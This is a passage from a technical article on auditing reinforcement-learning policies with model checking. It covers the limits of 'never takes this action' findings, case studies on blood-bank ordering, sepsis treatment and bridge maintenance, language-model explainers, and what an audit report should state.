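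Some of the tested policies have a filter that restricts the network to the actions available in the current state. The filter makes training easier, but Vinzent and colleagues found these policies particularly hard to analyse.

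## From the model to the deployed system: what an audit may conclude

If a search of the platelet chain finds no 25-unit order, that result holds for the policy, environment model and starting states that the auditor analysed. Any of these can differ in a working blood bank.

### When the policy changes

The audited policy includes everything that turns the network's output into an action. COOL-MC's rule replaces an order too large for the shelves with no order, whereas a real ordering system might reduce the order until it fits. With 10 units in stock, a pick of 25 would then become an order of 20, so the bank could place an order size that the network never picks.

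A retrained network needs a new audit even if it behaves exactly like the old one in the model. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained 100 networks to imitate the best policy for a taxi with five jobs to complete. The networks learned from the same data and differed only in their random seeds. For 82 of them, COOL-MC built identical chains, in which the taxi always finishes. Yet many of these 82 differed in which inputs influenced them most. This combination of identical behaviour and different internals is called the "Rashomon effect".

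Gross and colleagues then gave five of the 82 networks longer tasks. The table shows the probability that each one completes every job.

| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |

Two networks with the same chain have the same unused actions in that model, but they can choose differently in states outside the chain. The taxi enters such states after the fifth job, and the different results show that the five networks no longer pick the same actions there. The taxi has only six actions, so these failures probably come from actions the networks already used, taken in the wrong states. A previously unused action could more easily appear in a policy with 31 order sizes.

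A developer who expects to retrain can check several networks together. Gross and colleagues combined the five taxi networks into a permissive policy, which allows an action in a state if at least one of the networks picks it there. The result is an MDP, because some states again offer a choice of actions. If no run of this MDP contains an action, none of the five networks uses it, and neither does a majority vote among them, though a sixth network still could. The combined MDP had 6,209 states, compared with 72,064 in the full model.

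### Transitions missing from the model

A model built from records can lack transitions that are possible in reality. To build its sepsis model, *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) counts how often patients in state s who received treatment a were in state s′ four hours later, then divides by the number of times patients in s received a. Any transition that no patient in the records made therefore has a probability of zero in the model.

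Choudhary and colleagues use this estimate only if a treatment occurs about 20 times or more in the state. But if a particular move is absent from 20 independent observations, its probability could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. The model can therefore omit fairly common moves.

Treatments below the threshold get the average transition probabilities of the treatments above it. If only one treatment in a state passes the threshold, all 25 have identical effects there, so a policy can pick any of them without changing the survival probability. In a state labelled "maximum fluids, maximum vasopressors", doctors may therefore have hardly ever given that treatment, and the modelled outcome would come from other treatments. An auditor should check the treatment counts in the records for the roughly 20 states with that label.

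The policy already reaches all 717 states in the sepsis model, so a missing transition cannot make a state look unreachable. This can happen in other models, such as the one-way chain from earlier, where action d is unused because no transition leads to s4. If s1 led to s4 with probability 0.001, the policy would take d with probability 0.0009. If s4 also led to ten more states where the policy took ten other new actions, leaving out the transition from s1 to s4 would make all eleven actions look unused.

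Modelling assumptions can also remove transitions. For example, the platelet model caps daily demand at 20 units, and in the bridge model, a bridge without maintenance loses at most one condition level a year. But real bridges can fail without warning, as Gross points out using the Carola Bridge in Dresden, which collapsed in 2024. The chain contains no sudden drop from condition 8 to condition 3, so checking it may not reveal which repairs the network would pick after one.

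### Why "never" and "rarely" need different checks

As the arrow-following search showed, whether a policy ever takes an action depends only on which transitions are possible. How often it takes that action also depends on the probabilities of those transitions.

Gross suggests varying the platelet model's parameters to test the policy against seasonal changes or a pandemic. Changing average demand cannot alter the list of unused orders while the cap stays at 20, because a Poisson distribution gives every demand from 0 to 20 a positive probability whatever its average. But it could greatly change the expected wait for the 19-unit order. If Wednesday's average rose from 8 to 10 units, a demand of exactly 20 would become about 12 times as likely, and three such Wednesdays in a row about 1,600 times as likely.

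The cap would also matter more. With a Wednesday average of 16, about 13% of Wednesdays would have demand above 20, and the model would leave all of them out.

For a fixed policy, adding transitions can make more states reachable but never fewer. The auditor can therefore add every transition that experts consider plausible and rebuild the chain. If an action is still unused, it is also unused in every model that contains only some of those transitions. The added transitions' probabilities don't need careful estimates, since any positive values lead to the same set of unused actions.

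For platelet demand, the auditor needs to rebuild the chain only once, because every demand of 30 or more has the same effect. A chain that allows every demand from 0 to 30 on every day covers all demand patterns, including a pandemic or a run of busy days. If the policy doesn't order 25 units anywhere in that chain, no change in demand can make it do so. A late delivery still could, so the auditor would have to add a transition in which the pending order does not arrive.

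For a rare action, the auditor has to vary the probabilities too, and report the range of results. In a small test of this kind in the bridge study, Gross rebuilt the chain with different four-year budgets. The probability of running out of money was 2.02 × 10⁻⁶ with a budget of 9 and 4.69 × 10⁻⁷ with a budget of 11. Changing the budget also changes which repairs are affordable, and therefore which transitions are possible, so it could change the list of unused actions. The study reports action labels only for the original budget of 10.

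### Other starting states

Every bridge in the model starts in condition 7, 8 or 9, as if it had recently opened. A city that wants to use the policy on old bridges needs a chain with different starting states. The auditor can add an artificial initial state with a transition to each plausible combination of conditions, as in the sepsis model for incoming patients, and ignore that state's action label.

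The broadest version of this check queries the network on every state in the model, treating each one as a possible start. For the platelet model's 1.68 million states, this would take about half an hour at one millisecond per query. If the network never picks the action, a missing transition or an unusual start cannot make it appear, provided that every real situation matches one of the model's states.

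### Coarse states and wrong observations

COOL-MC gives the sepsis network only the cluster centres, but in a hospital the network would receive each patient's own measurements. Two patients in the same cluster could therefore get different treatments, and one might get a treatment that the network never picks for any centre. An auditor could look for such cases by running the network on the individual records behind the clusters. A region proof that covers the full range of measurements in each cluster would be stronger but harder to obtain.

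The inputs can also be wrong. The bridge model assumes exact inspections, but Gross cites evidence that inspectors' ratings of the same component can differ by several points. For the platelet policy, Gross proposes testing whether small counting errors change its orders.

A permissive policy can cover many errors at once. In each state, it allows every action that the network picks for any observation within the expected error. If the count for each of the five shelf-life groups can be wrong by one unit, there are up to 3⁵ = 243 possible observations per state. The auditor can add the monitoring variable q from earlier, hide it from the network, and check

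P<=0 [ F q=1 ]

on the resulting MDP. If this is true, no sequence of such errors can trigger the action in that model.

### Can a small model stand in for a large environment?

Gross argues in the bridge study that developers can debug a policy from a large or continuous environment by using a small discrete model that captures the environment's essential structure. The formal guarantees apply only to the small model, but Gross describes the anomalies found in it as "properties of the policy itself" that "potentially carry over to similar environments".

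This argument is stronger for actions that the policy takes than for actions it doesn't take. If the network picks a dangerous action for some input in the small model, it will pick the same action whenever that input occurs elsewhere, so the developer only has to check whether the real environment can produce the input. For an unused action there is no such input to check. The real environment has states that the small model lacks, and the network might pick the action in any of them, so testing in the small model cannot rule the action out.

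There is little evidence about how often findings carry over from the model to the deployed system. Gross trained the bridge policy on the same MDP that COOL-MC later analysed, so that study doesn't test whether they do. The taxi experiments come closer to testing this, although they change only the number of jobs. All five networks in the table fail by the ninth job. Gross found that four of the six networks that language models wrote for two jobs also complete a third.

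A small model also limits what the network observes. Suppose a policy for individual platelet pools orders 77 pools only when exactly 43 are in stock. The platelet model counts stock in units of four pools and never produces a stock of 43, so the order would look unused. The auditor can repeat the search with units of two pools and then one to find actions that the coarse model missed.

### Models learned from data

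Some environments have no written model. For these, *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) describes how to learn a discrete model from a trained policy's interaction with its environment and bound the model's error. An encoder assigns each real state to one of a finite number of discrete states. The method also distils the original policy into a second one that chooses actions based on the discrete state. A model checker can then analyse this distilled policy in the learned model.

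The error bound uses two averages over the states that the distilled policy visits. L_R is the average difference between real and modelled rewards, and L_P is the average distance between the real and modelled distributions of the next state. With a discount factor γ below 1, which makes later events count for less, the average difference in behaviour is at most

(L_R + γ · L_P) / (1 − γ).

If γ = 0.99, L_R = 0 and L_P = 0.001, the bound is 0.099. An event with a discounted probability of zero in the learned model could have a discounted probability of almost 0.1 in the real environment, on average over the visited states. This bound may be precise enough for estimating common failures, but it can't establish that an event never happens.

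Discounting also gives late events little weight. With γ = 0.99, an action that first occurs at step 1,000 contributes about 0.00004. Raising γ toward 1 would give late actions more weight, but the bound would grow without limit.

The guarantee for individual states is weakest where the policy rarely goes. Delgrange and colleagues also bound the difference between two real states that share a discrete state, by multiplying the average bound by the sum of the inverses of their visiting frequencies. If the policy spends a thousandth of its time in each of the two states, an average bound of 0.099 becomes 198, which is useless as a limit on a probability. Yet an auditor would most expect an unusual action in these rarely visited states.

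The bounds also assume that the environment keeps returning to all its states and that the encoder never merges states with different labels. The bounds apply to the distilled policy, so a developer who wants to rely on them has to deploy that policy instead of the original network.

### Comparing the policy with practice and logs

In the sepsis study, Gross describes two earlier ways of checking treatment policies. Komorowski and colleagues used patient records to estimate how well a learned policy would perform, giving more weight to patients whose actual treatment resembled the policy's choices. Jia and colleagues used hazard analysis, a safety-engineering method, to identify unsafe behaviour before deployment. Neither method is action reachability analysis, and according to Gross, nobody had previously applied probabilistic model checking to reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment.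 Gross's three case studies analyse policies in models and don't compare the results with logs from deployed systems.

The sepsis data would allow a comparison with medical practice. Choudhary and colleagues show how to estimate the doctors' policy as the share of times they gave each treatment in each state. For every treatment the trained policy never picks, an auditor could report how often doctors used it and for which patients. If doctors gave a treatment thousands of times, clinicians should review its absence from the trained policy, even if that policy maximizes the modelled probability of survival.

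After deployment, a single log entry showing an "unused" action proves that the finding doesn't hold for the real system. A program can also use the logs to detect problems earlier, by checking after every step whether the model allows the transition that just occurred and whether the new state belongs to the policy's chain. If the blood bank enters a state outside the 5,209 in that chain, the assumptions behind "never" have failed, even if the bank has placed no unexpected order. A person can then take over the ordering until the auditor has corrected the model and rebuilt the chain.

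### Explanations written by language models

Auditors may also read a language model's explanation of why a policy avoids an action. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) tests whether language models understand the environments they have to explain. The models answered questions about seven small environments, including Frozen Lake, a job-scheduling task and a dam. They had to say, for example, which action is best in a state, which of two states is safer, and whether a group of states contains a dead end, from which the goal is unreachable. The model checker Storm computed the correct answers.

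| Respondent | Average score, difficult questions |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.70 |
| Random answers | 0.51 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.43 |

On randomly selected questions, Gemma 3 1B scored 0.55, about the same as guessing. Gross and Spieker caution that the results may not transfer to larger tasks or proprietary models.

None of the questions asks whether a particular policy ever takes an action. The dead-end questions are the closest, since they also concern which states are reachable. They were the hardest type, with an average score of 0.59. Even Qwen3.5 did no better than chance on them in the job-scheduling and dam tasks, scoring 0.5.

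Two taxi networks with identical chains can rely on different inputs, so an explanation that is correct for one may be wrong for the other. If a language model writes that "the policy never orders 25 units because fresh stock is high", the auditor should first use a model checker to verify that the policy never places that order, then test whether high fresh stock is the reason in that particular network.

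### What to report for each unused action

An audit report should give enough detail for someone else to repeat the search and recognise when the result no longer applies. A report on a 25-unit platelet order could include the following.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Policy | Version of the weights, how the system selects an action from the scores, and what happens to orders that don't fit |
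| Model | Version of the PRISM file, range of demand, delivery rules and starting states |
| Result | Whether P<=0 [ F "pr25" ] is true, and whether the builder explored every reachable state |
| Label | Whether "pr25" records the network's pick or the executed order |
| Opportunity | Number of reachable states in which the bank could order 25 units |
| Closest decision | Smallest gap between the score for 25 units and the chosen order's score |
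| Unreachable states | Number of other states in the model in which the network picks 25 units |
| Robustness | Transitions, starting states and observation errors added, and any that made the order appear |
| Importance | Lowest expected penalty that any policy can achieve with and without the order |
| Expiry | Changes to the system or log entries that require a new audit |

If the order is possible but rare, the report should replace "never" with the probability of it occurring within a stated period, and give the range of that probability across the parameter checks. If the policy does not place the order under any demand from 0 to 30, the auditor could write, "With these weights and ordering rules, the policy never orders 25 units from the listed starting stocks for any demand from 0 to 30, provided stock counts are correct and deliveries arrive on time."
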